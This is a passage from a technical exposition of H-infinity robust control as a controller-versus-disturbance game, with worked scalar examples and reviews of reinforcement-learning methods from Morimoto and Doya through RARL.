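With the numbers filled in and γ = 1.44, the equation becomes 0.19165P² − 6.48165P − 1 = 0, whose positive root is P = 33.97. The adversary raises the weight on the next state from P to S = 53.81, an increase of 58 per cent, and the controller's gain is K = −5.4957. Substituting u = −Kx into w* gives w = −Lx with L = 0.8834.

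We can check these values by playing the game from x = 1. The controller alone would shrink the state to 0.227 of its size at each step, but the adversary pushes outwards and raises the factor to 0.359. The energy of z totals 35.83 and that of w totals 0.896. Subtracting 2.0736 × 0.896 from 35.83 gives 33.97, which is P.

For plants with several states the same steps work with matrices. Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, give the equations for a disturbance that acts on the state directly. With a matrix C in front of w, and Q and R weighting state and control effort, they become

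P = Q + AᵀPΛ⁻¹A, where Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²CCᵀ)P,

and γ²I − CᵀPC must have only positive eigenvalues. The controller is u = −R⁻¹BᵀPΛ⁻¹Ax, and the worst disturbance is w = γ⁻²CᵀPΛ⁻¹Ax.

The same Riccati equation appears in risk-sensitive control, which has no opponent. Risk-sensitive control minimises the average of an exponential of the cost under random noise, which gives extra weight to rare, high-cost runs. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) traces this problem to Jacobson in 1973 and its link with H-infinity design to Glover and Doyle in 1988.

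### A price or a budget

The original problem concerned disturbances of a given energy, while this game lets the adversary use any amount at a penalty of γ² per unit. The two versions are closely related. From x = 1, the adversary above uses 0.896 units of energy. It would have played the same way with no penalty and a total energy limit of 0.896, because γ² is the penalty at which it chooses to use exactly that much. Karapetyan and colleagues find this penalty by trial and error when the limit is 1 and the starting state is not zero. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) also begins with a limit, on the adversary's average power, and solves the penalised version first. Its plant is subject to both random noise and an adversary, so the problem reduces to LQR without the adversary and to the H-infinity problem without the noise.

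The penalty that matches a fixed budget depends on the starting state. From x = 2, the same adversary would use four times as much disturbance energy, 3.59 units, so a budget of 0.896 would correspond to a higher penalty there. The penalised game gives one gain K for all starting states. Limiting the size of w at each step is a different restriction, and no single penalty reproduces it.

### When the adversary can win without limit

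Completing the square in w required γ² to exceed c²P. To see why, suppose the state is at zero and the adversary applies a push w. The push subtracts γ²w² from the adversary's payoff and moves the state by cw, which adds c²Pw² to the payoff later. If c²P is larger than γ², the adversary gains from any push and gains more from a bigger one, so the game has no finite value. At γ = 1.44, a push subtracts 2.07 per unit of energy and adds only 0.76, so from rest the adversary does best by not pushing.

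The solution of the Riccati equation must also satisfy c²P < γ². At γ = 0.9 the equation still has a positive root, P = 37.15, but c²P is 0.836 and γ² is 0.81. A program that didn't check the inequality would return K = −6.03 and report a level of 0.9, although the true norm of that controller is 0.927.

The failure also appears when one solves the equation iteratively, starting from P = 1 and substituting each value into the right-hand side. Each update adds one step to the game. At γ = 1.44 the values are 7.12, 22.95, 31.99, 33.70 and 33.94, and they converge to 33.97. At γ = 0.9 they are 7.21, 24.25, 34.76 and 36.82. The last value exceeds the limit of 0.81/0.0225 = 36, so the controller can hold the level of 0.9 in a game of four steps but not five.

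Engineers usually want to know the lowest γ they can achieve. Doyle and colleagues give no formula for it, so finding it takes a search over γ, just as calculating a norm does. For the scalar plant, 1.44 works and zero does not, so the search starts with that interval and halves it after each test. The levels 0.72, 0.90 and 0.91125 fail, while 1.08, 0.99, 0.945, 0.9225 and 0.916875 work. These eight tests place the lowest level between 0.911 and 0.917.

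With one state there is a shortcut. At the lowest level γ² equals c²P, so 1/P and c²/γ² cancel in the Riccati equation and leave P = 1 + a²/b² = 37. The lowest level is therefore 0.15 × √37 = 0.912, and the gain there is K = a/b = −6. Under this controller the plant becomes

x⁺ = 2.7x − 0.45 × 6x − 0.15w = −0.15w,

so the controller cancels the plant's dynamics completely, and each push is gone one step after it arrives. A push of energy 1 causes error energy of 0.0225 × 37 = 0.8325, regardless of its size, sign or timing. Every disturbance is equally bad, and the adversary has no favourite.

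### Three controllers compared

The frequency formula for the H-infinity norm, which Guo and Hu (2022), in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, write out for discrete time, becomes short when there is only one state. Let f = 2.7 + 0.45K be the factor by which the undisturbed state changes at each step. Then

‖G‖∞ = 0.15√(1 + K²) / (1 − |f|).

For positive f, the worst disturbance is constant. Holding w at 1 moves the state to a distance of 0.15/(1 − f) from zero, and the magnitude of z there is √(1 + K²) times that distance.

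| Controller | Gain K | Undisturbed factor f | H-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR (γ infinite) | −5.2025 | 0.359 | 1.24 |
| Game at γ = 1.44 | −5.4957 | 0.227 | 1.08 |
| Game at the lowest γ | −6 | 0 | 0.912 |

LQR necessarily has the lowest average cost under random noise. Its norm of 1.24 is also below the chosen γ of 1.44, so an engineer who needed only that guarantee could have kept LQR. Every K between about −6.66 and −4.95 meets the same level. All these controllers are robustly stabilising, meaning that the undisturbed state returns to rest and the norm is below γ. Solving the game gives the one with the lowest worst-case value of J. Its norm is 1.08, well below 1.44, so the γ an engineer enters into the software shouldn't be mistaken for the norm of the resulting controller.

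The norm has a kink at its lowest point, where the gain is −6. As the gain moves from −5.2 towards −6, f is positive and the worst disturbance is a steady push. The norm falls over this range, by about 0.26 per unit of gain just before −6. Beyond −6, f is negative, so the controller overcorrects and the worst disturbance changes sign at every step. The norm then rises by about 0.56 per unit. Guo and Hu point out that the norm can lack a derivative at such optimal points, which complicates any method that follows a gradient.

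### The saddle point and who commits to what

At γ = 1.44 neither player can do better by changing its own play alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a saddle point, or a Nash equilibrium. Written out, with u* and w* for the two best strategies,

J(u*, any w) ≤ J(u*, w*) ≤ J(any u, w*).

For the left-hand inequality, put the two completed squares back together. Along any path of the plant,

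x² + u² − γ²w² = Px² − P(x⁺)² + (1 + b²S)(u + Kx)² − (γ² − c²P)(w − w*)².

If the controller plays u = −Kx, the first square vanishes. In the sum over time, the terms in P cancel in pairs except at the two ends, and J cannot exceed P times the square of the starting state. If the system starts at rest, J cannot exceed zero, which is the energy bound the design began with.

The right-hand inequality depends on how the adversary commits. Suppose it fixes its whole sequence of pushes in advance, as in the open-loop form that Karapetyan and colleagues describe. From x = 1 the pushes are −0.8834, −0.318, −0.114, and so on, and no choice of control inputs brings J below 33.97. If the adversary instead follows the rule w = −0.8834x whatever the controller does, the controller can make J fall without limit by setting u = 0. Each step then adds x² to J and subtracts 1.618x² for the adversary's push,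 while the state grows by a factor of 2.83. Against a fixed rule, the inequality therefore holds only among controllers that bring the state back to rest. This restriction is minor in theory, but it causes real trouble for algorithms that adjust the two players in turn by following gradients.

### Why nonlinear disturbances are covered

The worst disturbance is linear, w = −0.8834x, but the bound holds for nonlinear disturbances too, because the identity above holds for any w at each step. The disturbance can come from a formula, a table, a random number generator or an opponent who remembers the entire past. Zhang and colleagues use this to treat a linear model as an approximation to a nonlinear plant, with w representing the difference between them.

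For the scalar plant, the claim can be checked by hand. Suppose the true next state differs from the model's by an error e(x). With the game controller at γ = 1.44, the next state's magnitude is at most 0.227|x| + |e(x)|, so the state shrinks if |e(x)| ≤ c|x| for some constant c < 0.773. This condition allows nonlinear errors such as 0.7x sin(100x). The limit on c is 0.641 for LQR and 1 for the controller with K = −6. Dividing 0.15√(1 + K²) by the norm gives the same three limits, as the small-gain theorem implies.

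*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) treats a neural network's contribution as a disturbance to a controller designed beforehand. The control input is a weighted average of the designed controller's output and that of the network, which is still learning. On the scalar plant with K = −6, suppose the network's output always lies between 0 and 12x. Then it differs from the designed input by at most 6|x|. If the network's weight in the average is α, it shifts the next state by at most 0.45 × 6α|x| = 2.7α|x|, and the loop is stable for any α below 0.37, whatever the network outputs within that range. Limiting α also limits how much a good network can contribute.

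### When the controller cannot see the state

So far the controller has measured x exactly. With only noisy measurements it has to estimate the state, as an LQG controller does. Doyle and colleagues solved the worst-case version in continuous time. Let the plant be dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, let z consist of C₁x and u, and let the measurement be C₂x plus sensor noise, which is also part of w. A controller with norm below γ exists exactly when three conditions hold. The first is that

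AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X = 0

has a stabilising solution X with no negative eigenvalues. This is the continuous-time version of the control game. The second is that the corresponding equation for estimation,

AY + YAᵀ + B₁B₁ᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y = 0,

has such a solution Y. The third couples the two: the largest eigenvalue of XY must be below γ².

The coupling condition compares two amounts of energy. Up to the present, the adversary can move the state to x while choosing the sensor noise to keep the measurements at zero, so the controller has no sign of the change. This uses energy γ²xᵀY⁻¹x, after allowing for the errors it causes along the way. From then on, the adversary can obtain xᵀXx from the state it has reached. If xᵀXx exceeds γ²xᵀY⁻¹x for some x, the adversary can start from a zero state and violate the bound.

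A small example shows how much the coupling condition matters. Take dx/dt = x + u + w₁ with the measurement y = x + w₂. Both Riccati equations become (1 − γ⁻²)X² − 2X − 1 = 0, which has a suitable solution for every γ above 1. At γ = 2 the solutions are X = Y = 3.10. Their product is 9.6, which exceeds γ² = 4, so no controller achieves that level even though each equation has a suitable solution. The product falls below γ² only when γ exceeds 1 + √3, or about 2.73. If the state were measured, the engineer could bring γ as close to 1 as the motor's strength allowed. Doyle and colleagues note that, in general, the coupling condition is the most likely of the three to fail first as γ decreases.

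Their controller is built like an LQG controller, with two differences. The estimator predicts the state as if the worst disturbance, γ⁻²B₁ᵀX times the estimated state, were always acting on the plant. Its correction gain also depends on X, and therefore on which errors matter, whereas a Kalman filter has the same gain whatever the estimate is used for. At γ = 3 in the example, the correction gain is 12.9 and the norm is just under 3. The LQG controller for the same plant with unit noise has a correction gain of 2.41 and a norm of 5.37.

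### The game as a general method

Doyle and colleagues used the game mainly to interpret formulas they could prove by other means, while Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard built the whole theory on it. Their book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (1995) argues that dynamic games are the most natural time-domain approach to worst-case design. The approach is appealing largely because a game has to specify what each player knows and when, and the designer can change those assumptions and solve the game again.

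Suppose the controller of the scalar plant receives each measurement one step late. It can predict the present state from the last one it saw and its own input, but it does not know the latest push. By the time it can respond, the push's effect on the state has grown by a factor of 2.7. If the controller then cancels the state completely, a single push of size 1 moves the state by 0.15, then by 0.405, and requires a control input of 2.43. The error energy is 6.09, compared with 0.83 without the delay. Solving the game with delayed measurements gives a lowest level of 2.48, compared with 0.912 when measurements arrive on time. The delay nearly triples the best achievable norm, and no choice of weights or better controller for the same problem can recover the difference.

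### Nonlinear plants and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The derivation relied on linearity in one place, the guess that the outcome from state x is Px². For a nonlinear plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)w, the outcome is some unknown function V(x), but the reasoning is otherwise the same. Let q(x) be the cost of being in state x, and let ∇V be the slope of V in each direction. If V is smooth, it satisfies

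0 = min over u, max over w, of q + |u|² − γ²|w|² + ∇V·(f + gu + kw).

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The best moves are u = −½gᵀ∇V and w = kᵀ∇V/(2γ²), and inserting them leaves

0 = q + ∇V·f − ¼|gᵀ∇V|² + |kᵀ∇V|²/(4γ²).

If the plant is linear, q is quadratic and V = xᵀXx, this is the first of the two Riccati equations above.

With one state the equation can be solved by hand, because it is a quadratic equation for the slope of V at each x. Take dx/dt = x³ + u + w, with q = x² and γ = 2. Near zero the cubic term is negligible, and the linear design gives u = −1.155x. That controller fails without any disturbance once |x| exceeds 1.07, because x³ then outgrows it. The exact solution is

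u = −(x³ ± √(x⁶ + 0.75x²))/0.75, with the sign of x in front of the root.

At x = 2, the plant pushes the state outwards with a strength of 8. The linear controller pushes back with 2.3 and the nonlinear controller with 21.6. The nonlinear controller brings the state back from any distance, provided the actuator is strong enough.

With two states, the slope of V has two components, and one equation no longer determines both. The equation is now a partial differential equation, and in general its solution has no known formula. V may not be smooth either. A pendulum hanging straight down can swing up to the left or to the right at the same cost, so V has a crease there, and the numerical method must handle points where the slope does not exist.

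The standard numerical approach stores V on a grid of states. At 100 points per state variable, the pendulum's angle and speed need only 10,000 values. Six state variables need 10¹² values, or 8 terabytes at ordinary precision. A drone has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, and would need 10²⁴ values. By comparison, the Riccati solution for twelve states is a symmetric matrix with 78 different entries. V can also be expanded as a polynomial around the point of rest, which takes only about 1,800 coefficients up to fourth order in twelve variables. However, the result is accurate only near that point, where the linear design was already adequate.

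## Learning the solution of the game from data

Solving either the Riccati equation or the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation requires the plant's equations, and solving the second on a grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Reinforcement learning can ease both problems by estimating the value function from observed trajectories and representing it as a function with adjustable parameters. Morimoto and Doya did this for the H-infinity game in 2000. Control engineers have since developed methods that recover the Riccati solution itself from recorded data.

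### An actor, a disturber and a critic

Morimoto and Doya worked with rewards, so the signs are the reverse of those in the previous section. To the ordinary reward r(x, u) they added a bonus for the energy of the disturbance:

q = r(x, u) + γ²w²

The controller's reward thus increases by γ² for each unit of disturbance energy, the same amount as the adversary's penalty earlier. The value V of a state is the integral of all future q, weighted by e^(−t/T), where the time constant T serves as a discount factor.

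The critic holds an estimate of V and corrects it with the temporal-difference error,

δ = q − V/T + dV/dt,

which is zero along any path that the critic has valued correctly. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic predicted. The scalar plant from the previous section shows the correction at work, in terms of cost and without a discount. Suppose the critic values the state at 30x² instead of the correct 33.97x². From x = 1, the game at γ = 1.44 costs 29.58 in the first step and leaves the state at 0.359, which the critic values at 3.88. The total is 33.46, so the critic's figure of 30 was too low by 3.46, and it raises its estimate.

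The actor and the disturber, Morimoto and Doya's name for the adversary, each apply their current rule plus a little random noise. When δ is positive, the program shifts the actor's parameters towards repeating its noise and the disturber's parameters away from repeating its own, since the disturber is trained to lower the reward. None of these updates uses the plant's equations, but the program must be able to apply whatever w the disturber outputs, which is easy in a simulator.

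Morimoto and Doya also gave a version of the method without a separate actor and disturber. If the designer knows how u and w enter the plant, the slope of V determines both, as in the Isaacs equation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a TU Delft master's thesis by Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha (2026), describes the 2005 journal paper on this work once as model-free and once as requiring the full dynamics. The two versions of the method probably explain the contradiction.

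### What the pendulum tests established

The first test used the pendulum's linear equations near the upright position, with γ = 2.0. The value function then has only three unknown numbers, and the Riccati equation gives their correct values. When the program computed u and w from the slope of V, all three converged to those values. With the actor, disturber and critic, the gains almost converged within about 300 trials. Morimoto and Doya started the learning from a stabilising controller they had designed beforehand.

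This test checks whether the learning rule finds the solution of the game, but that solution may not be robust enough for a given job. With unit weights and no discount, the Riccati equation at γ = 2 gives a gain on the angle of 26.2, compared with 19.7 for LQR. A 3 kg pendulum needs a gain above 29.4, as calculated earlier, so it would fall under either controller. This is consistent with the small-gain theorem, since a level of 2 guarantees stability for a loss of up to half the motor's strength, and tripling the mass is equivalent to losing two thirds.

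The second test was the full swing-up, with the torque weight and γ given earlier and a reward of cos θ − 1 for the angle. A network of Gaussian bumps represented the value function, and the program also learned how strongly the torque acts on the pendulum. After 1,000 trials on the nominal pendulum, both the robust controller and a standard one, trained without a disturber, could swing the pendulum up and hold it. The standard controller needed fewer swings, but only the robust one also worked on the heavier pendulum. The robust controller's value function had a sharper ridge along the paths that lead upright, and because the torque follows the slope, the controller pushed the pendulum back towards those paths harder.

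The result is encouraging, but it rests on a single altered pendulum. Morimoto and Doya didn't compare the robust controller with an ordinary one that penalised torque less, which would also have pushed harder. They also didn't calculate a gain, phase or delay margin. The heavier pendulum favours high gains, which would have been a disadvantage if the motor had responded with a delay.

### What a discount does to the guarantee

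Morimoto and Doya's controller also lacks the usual H-infinity guarantee, because a finite discounted cost does not prove that a controller stabilises the system. If a state follows x⁺ = ax, the discounted cost is finite whenever λa² is below 1. With a discount factor of λ = 0.9, the cost is therefore finite even for a = 1.05, where the system is unstable.

Multiplying the state, the control input and the disturbance at step t by λ^(t/2) turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one for a plant whose coefficients are all √λ times the real ones. Discounting therefore means solving the game for a plant whose state grows more slowly, or decays faster, than the real one's. In continuous time, discounting subtracts 1/(2T) from every growth rate, where T is the discount time constant. The deviation of a 1 m upright pendulum from vertical grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second, so if T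 is below 0.16 seconds, the pendulum model used in the design is already stable without control.

Whether the optimal controller leaves the real plant unstable depends on how heavily the cost penalises control effort. Take x⁺ = 1.05x + u with a cost of x² + Ru² and λ = 0.9. The optimal controller stabilises the plant when R is 1 but stops doing so when R rises above about 327. When R is 1,000, it lets the state grow by 2.3 per cent per step, whereas the undiscounted optimal controller shrinks it by 5.6 per cent. The scalar plant of the previous section is at much less risk of being left unstable, because a state that nearly triples at each step incurs a large cost even when discounted. The game controller at γ = 1.44 stabilises that plant unless λ falls below about 0.325.

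A discount also makes the attenuation level of a stable loop look better than it is. For the best controller of the scalar plant, λ = 0.9 lowers the calculated norm from 0.912 to 0.865, because the error comes one step after the disturbance that caused it and is therefore discounted more.

A discount is hard to avoid in some problems. For example, an aircraft that follows a moving target has to keep its controls deflected, so the undiscounted cost of effort never stops growing. Mishra and Ghosh (2020) therefore use a discounted attenuation condition in *H∞ Tracking Control via Variable Gain Gradient Descent-Based Integral Reinforcement Learning*. Without a disturbance, the tracking error goes to zero if the discount rate is below a certain bound. Above the bound, they guarantee only that the error stays within some finite region. They recommend a small discount rate, a heavy weight on tracking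 errors, or both. Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha avoids the discount by adding the integral of the tracking error to the plant's state, which turns tracking into ordinary regulation.

### Q-learning with two players

Al-Tamimi, Lewis and Abu-Khalaf brought Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to the linear H-infinity game in 2007. The Q-function gives the cost from state x if the players choose u and w now and play their best from the next step on. For the scalar plant it is

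Q(x, u, w) = x² + u² − γ²w² + P(2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w)².

Multiplied out at γ = 1.44 and P = 33.97, this becomes

Q = 248.6x² + 7.88u² − 1.31w² − 82.5xu − 27.5xw + 4.59uw.

Setting the slopes in u and w to zero at x = 1 gives u = 5.50 and w = −0.88, the same moves that the Riccati equation gave. The program needs only the six coefficients, not the plant's parameters 2.7, 0.45 and 0.15.

The method can find the six coefficients of Q from data. Each observed step gives one linear equation, because Q at the recorded x, u and w must equal the cost of that step plus the estimated value of the next state. In its simplest form, the method starts by setting the value of every next state to zero, fits the coefficients, computes the value of each state when both players play optimally, and fits again using those values. With exact data, the successive values of P are 1, 7.12, 22.95 and so on, the same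 as in the Riccati iteration.

If the controller applies exactly u = −Kx and the adversary exactly w = −Lx, all six products are multiples of x², so the data determine only one number instead of six. The engineer must therefore add separate probing signals, called excitation, to both inputs. The calculations in this form of Q-learning don't require a stabilising controller, but a real plant may need one while the program collects data. Without control, the scalar plant's state grows about 20,000-fold in ten steps.

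### The integral method, step by step

For plants in continuous time, the usual approach is integral reinforcement learning, which compares the change in value over a short interval with the cost accumulated during it. Let the plant be dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, with all three matrices unknown, and let the cost be xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²wᵀw, where Q is again the matrix of state weights. Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha gives the following version.

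1. Choose a controller u = −K₀x and a disturbance rule w = L₀x under which the loop is stable. L₀ can be zero.
2. Apply both rules to the plant with a probing signal added to each, and record x, u and w.
3. For each short interval of the record, write down the equation

   change in xᵀPx = ∫ [−xᵀQx − uᵢᵀRuᵢ + γ²wᵢᵀwᵢ + 2(u − uᵢ)ᵀRK⁺x + 2γ²(w − wᵢ)ᵀL⁺x] dt,

   where uᵢ = −Kᵢx and wᵢ = Lᵢx are the rules under evaluation, and u and w are the recorded inputs.
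4. Find the P, K⁺ and L⁺ that fit all these equations best, by least squares.
5. Replace Kᵢ and Lᵢ with K⁺ and L⁺, and return to step 3 with the same record until the gains settle.
6. Install the final controller.

The matrix A drops out because the measured change in x already includes its effect. B₁ and B₂ also drop out, because they appear only in the improved gains, K⁺ = R⁻¹B₂ᵀP and L⁺ = γ⁻²B₁ᵀP, which the program treats as unknowns.

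The calculation can be done by hand for the plant dx/dt = x + u + w. With unit weights and γ = 2, the solution is P = 3.097. Starting from K₀ = 2 and L₀ = 0, the first four iterations give P values of 2.5, 3.25, 3.103 and 3.097.

At γ = 1.2 the solution is 7.01, and the result depends much more on the starting gain. Although the LQR gain of 2.41 is stabilising, the first round from it produces a pair of rules that make the loop unstable. Later rounds give −5.30, −1.83 and −0.65, converging to −0.47, which also solves the Riccati equation but gives a controller that pushes the state away from rest. A start from K₀ = 6 does reach 7.01. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design* (Luo, Wu and Huang, 2013) explains that updating both rules at once amounts to Newton's method, and its procedure requires an initial value function from a suitable set. An engineer who doesn't know the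 plant can't easily tell whether a given start belongs to that set.

### Getting hold of the disturbance

Step 2 of the integral method requires the engineer to set the disturbance, which few plants allow. Luo and colleagues make this one of their main criticisms of on-policy learning, in which a program can evaluate only the rules that are running at the time. To evaluate a worst-case disturbance rule, an on-policy program has to make the real disturbance follow that rule, which they call impractical for most real systems.

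Their alternative is off-policy learning, which can evaluate one pair of rules on data that another pair produced. The integral equation above allows this because the terms in u − uᵢ and w − wᵢ correct for the difference between the pairs. Any varied disturbance can therefore supply the data, and the program can use the same record many times. Luo and colleagues' method requires knowing the matrices through which the inputs enter the plant, but not the plant's internal dynamics. They tested it in simulation on a linear F-16 model and a nonlinear actuator system.

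However, the program still needs the values that w took. A sensor might measure a gust, but when w stands for the difference between a model and the real plant, there is nothing separate to measure. These methods therefore suit a disturbance that enters at a known place and that the program can record.

Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha's simulated flight test shows how much the choice of disturbance affects the result. The plant is a linear model of the pitching motion of an F-16 whose elevator suddenly loses half its effectiveness. The program must find a new controller without a model of the damaged aircraft. It records 15 seconds of flight at 100 samples per second and solves for 18 unknowns. After six rounds, its gains differ from the model-based ones by a total of 0.009, and the largest gain is 13.7. An on-policy version, which installs each new controller after 2.5 seconds, ends within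 0.085 of the model-based gains.

In both versions, the first round produced a controller that would make the aircraft unstable. The off-policy program never applied that controller, but the on-policy program did, and the simulated aircraft diverged for some seconds before a later round recovered it.

The trial also relied on considerable prior knowledge. The thesis assumes that the time of the fault is known. The starting controller was the one for the healthy aircraft, which happened to stabilise the damaged one too. Each probing signal was a sum of four sine waves, chosen with some knowledge of the aircraft. The weights were halved after the fault to keep the lowest achievable γ about the same, and calculating that γ requires a model of the damaged aircraft.

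The disturbance in this design is the pitch-rate command, which a flight computer can change at will, so the learning method has the access it needs. But with this choice, the norm mostly reflects the fact that the aircraft follows the command, and gives little information about its response to gusts. Under a steady command of 1, any controller that tracks without error must produce a pitch rate of 1, and the model then settles at an angle of attack of 0.89. With the weights for the healthy aircraft, these two quantities alone contribute 0.90 to a squared norm of 1.00.

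### Noise, attacks and a safer start

*Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic H∞ control problem with unknown dynamics* (Sun and Jia, 2024) relaxes some of these conditions by allowing random noise whose strength depends on the state and the control input. Because larger control inputs can now add more noise, the Riccati equation has R + DᵀPD in place of R, where D describes how the control input affects the noise. The algorithm learns this extra term along with the gains, using data it collects once, and needs none of the plant's matrices.

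Sun and Jia use two loops. The inner loop improves the controller against a fixed disturbance rule, and the outer loop then strengthens the disturbance, starting from none. They prove that small errors in each round leave the result close to the true solution, which matters because a program can only estimate the averages over the noise that appear in the equations. The procedure needs a suitable stabilising controller to start from. The examples are simulations of systems with two and four states.

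The need for a stabilising initial controller has been hard to remove. Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha cites work by Lee and Lee from 2025 that trains an actor, a disturber and a critic to fly a quadcopter without one, but the training takes place before flight, when a crash does no damage. Vu and Doan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, instead build the initial controller from earlier trajectories. They compute a set of quantities from the state, larger than the state itself, and fit a linear model to them. They then design a stabilising controller for that model and convert it into initial parameters for the critic. From there the integral method takes over, and the linear model is no longer used. The method reuses stored data from the early part of a run, when the state is changing a lot, instead of probing the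 system continually.

Vu and Doan's game has two adversaries, one that adds false commands at the actuator and one that disturbs the state directly, each with its own energy penalty. The controller's output stays within the actuator's limits by construction, but the false command is added to that output, and the sum may exceed the limits. Vu and Doan prove that the state comes close to rest within a time that doesn't depend on where it started, provided it remains in a region chosen in advance. They acknowledge that they don't prove it remains there. Their method also requires knowing how the control input enters the plant.

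### Robust value iteration on real pendulums

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulation, but *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) tested its controllers on two physical machines. One was a cartpole, a pendulum hinged to a cart on a track, and the other was a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from the end of a rotating arm. In both, the motor has to swing the pendulum up and balance it.

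Robust fitted value iteration, the method of Lutter and colleagues, represents the value function V with a neural network. At each sampled state, it computes the best action and the worst disturbance from the slope of V, simulates a short stretch of motion, and trains the network to match the resulting value. The simulation requires an approximate model, which they took from rigid-body mechanics and the manufacturer's parameters. The method therefore learns from simulated data, but it doesn't need a grid of states.

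The adversary differs from the one in H-infinity control. It pays nothing for its energy but may not exceed a fixed size α, so a disturbance that acts directly on the state is

w = −α∇V/‖∇V‖.

The capped adversary pushes with full strength in the direction in which the value falls fastest. It keeps pushing just as hard as the state comes to rest, whereas the penalised adversary of the scalar plant, w = −0.8834x, fades. Lutter and colleagues varied the adversary's strength at random during training to keep the controller from adapting too closely to one fixed worst case. Other adversaries altered the action, the observation and the model's parameters, the last by up to 15 per cent. The formula for the controller's best action leaves out the adversary's effect on how strongly the motor acts, although that is the main effect of a heavier pendulum.

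In simulation with the nominal model, the robust method did worse on the Furuta pendulum than the same method without adversaries. Its average reward for the state was −37.0, against −22.3 (closer to zero is better). On the cartpole, the averages were −15.5 and −14.4, a difference well within the spread between runs.

The ranking was reversed on the physical machines. Lutter and colleagues attached small weights to the pendulums and compared their robust controller with the version without adversaries and with standard deep reinforcement learning, including controllers trained on randomly varied model parameters. The robust controller earned the highest state reward on both machines. Its best runs looked nearly the same at every weight, while the other controllers' best runs got worse as the pendulum became heavier. The robust controller failed slightly more often on the cartpole with added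 weight, where play in the gears kept it from balancing.

The controller achieved this by pushing harder, often close to the motor's limit, as soon as the pendulum left its intended path. This helped on the cartpole, where strong commands overcame friction in the drive and kept the cart centred. On the Furuta pendulum, strong commands combined with small delays in the control loop to make the motor chatter, switching rapidly back and forth while balancing the pendulum. Training for disturbances and wrong masses had produced a controller sensitive to delay, as the calculations for the simple pendulum would suggest.

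Lutter and colleagues also tried a version that trained on the states its current controller visited, instead of states from the whole operating range. With the same limits on the adversaries, it failed to learn either swing-up. The adversaries kept the pendulum from balancing, so the program never encountered the reward for holding it upright. It learned the task only with weaker adversaries.

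## Training neural-network policies against a learned adversary

Lutter and colleagues could compute the worst disturbance from the slope of the value function because they knew how forces entered their model. Such a formula is seldom available for a walking robot, whose feet strike and leave the ground. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second neural network to find harmful forces by trial and error. RARL brought the H-infinity game into deep reinforcement learning, and most later methods change one part of it.

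### Two networks that train in turn

Pinto and colleagues treat errors in a simulator as extra forces, as control engineers do. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force on the foot that opposes its motion. They present their method as an extension of Morimoto and Doya's actor and disturber to deep networks.

At each time step both networks receive the state of the simulated robot. The policy outputs motor commands, the adversary outputs forces on fixed points of the body, and the simulator applies both. The adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Training then alternates between two steps:

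1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulator, and update the policy several times to raise its reward.
2. Hold the policy fixed and update the adversary several times to lower that reward.

Both steps use trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change a network's behaviour. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 units.

The designer can choose where the adversary pushes, and so target the robot's suspected weak points. On the pendulum, the adversary learned to push a leaning pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to keep the pole upright and could run off its track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the policy could have responded by slowing the cart.

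### Fifty seeds on five simulated robots

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points (seeds), both with an adversary and with TRPO alone. The table gives the return, or total reward per run, of the best policy from each group when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
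| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, three links in a viscous fluid | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged jumper | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The best RARL policy scored 7 per cent higher than the best policy from ordinary training on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The best of fifty policies is weak evidence about a typical one. Averaged over all the seeds, RARL did better on all four harder tasks, and on Hopper its results also varied much less between seeds. Lower variation is useful in itself, because only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on a task like Walker2d produce a stable gait.

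After training, one robustness test trained a new adversary against each fixed policy, and others changed the mass of the torso or pole, the friction, or both. In the plotted curves, RARL policies kept more of their reward under most of these conditions. The adversary had never altered a mass during training, so the result supports the idea that forces can substitute for at least some model errors.

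However, the comparison policies had trained without any disturbance, so the experiments cannot separate the benefit of a learned adversary from the benefit of training with any disturbance. The tests covered only parametric uncertainty and did not include a delay like the one that made the earlier pendulum loop fail. They also all ran in the kind of simulator used for training.

### How RARL differs from the H-infinity game

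Pinto and colleagues write that they model robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) as an H-infinity optimal control problem. Both include an adversary, but RARL leaves out most of what H-infinity control uses to guarantee robustness.

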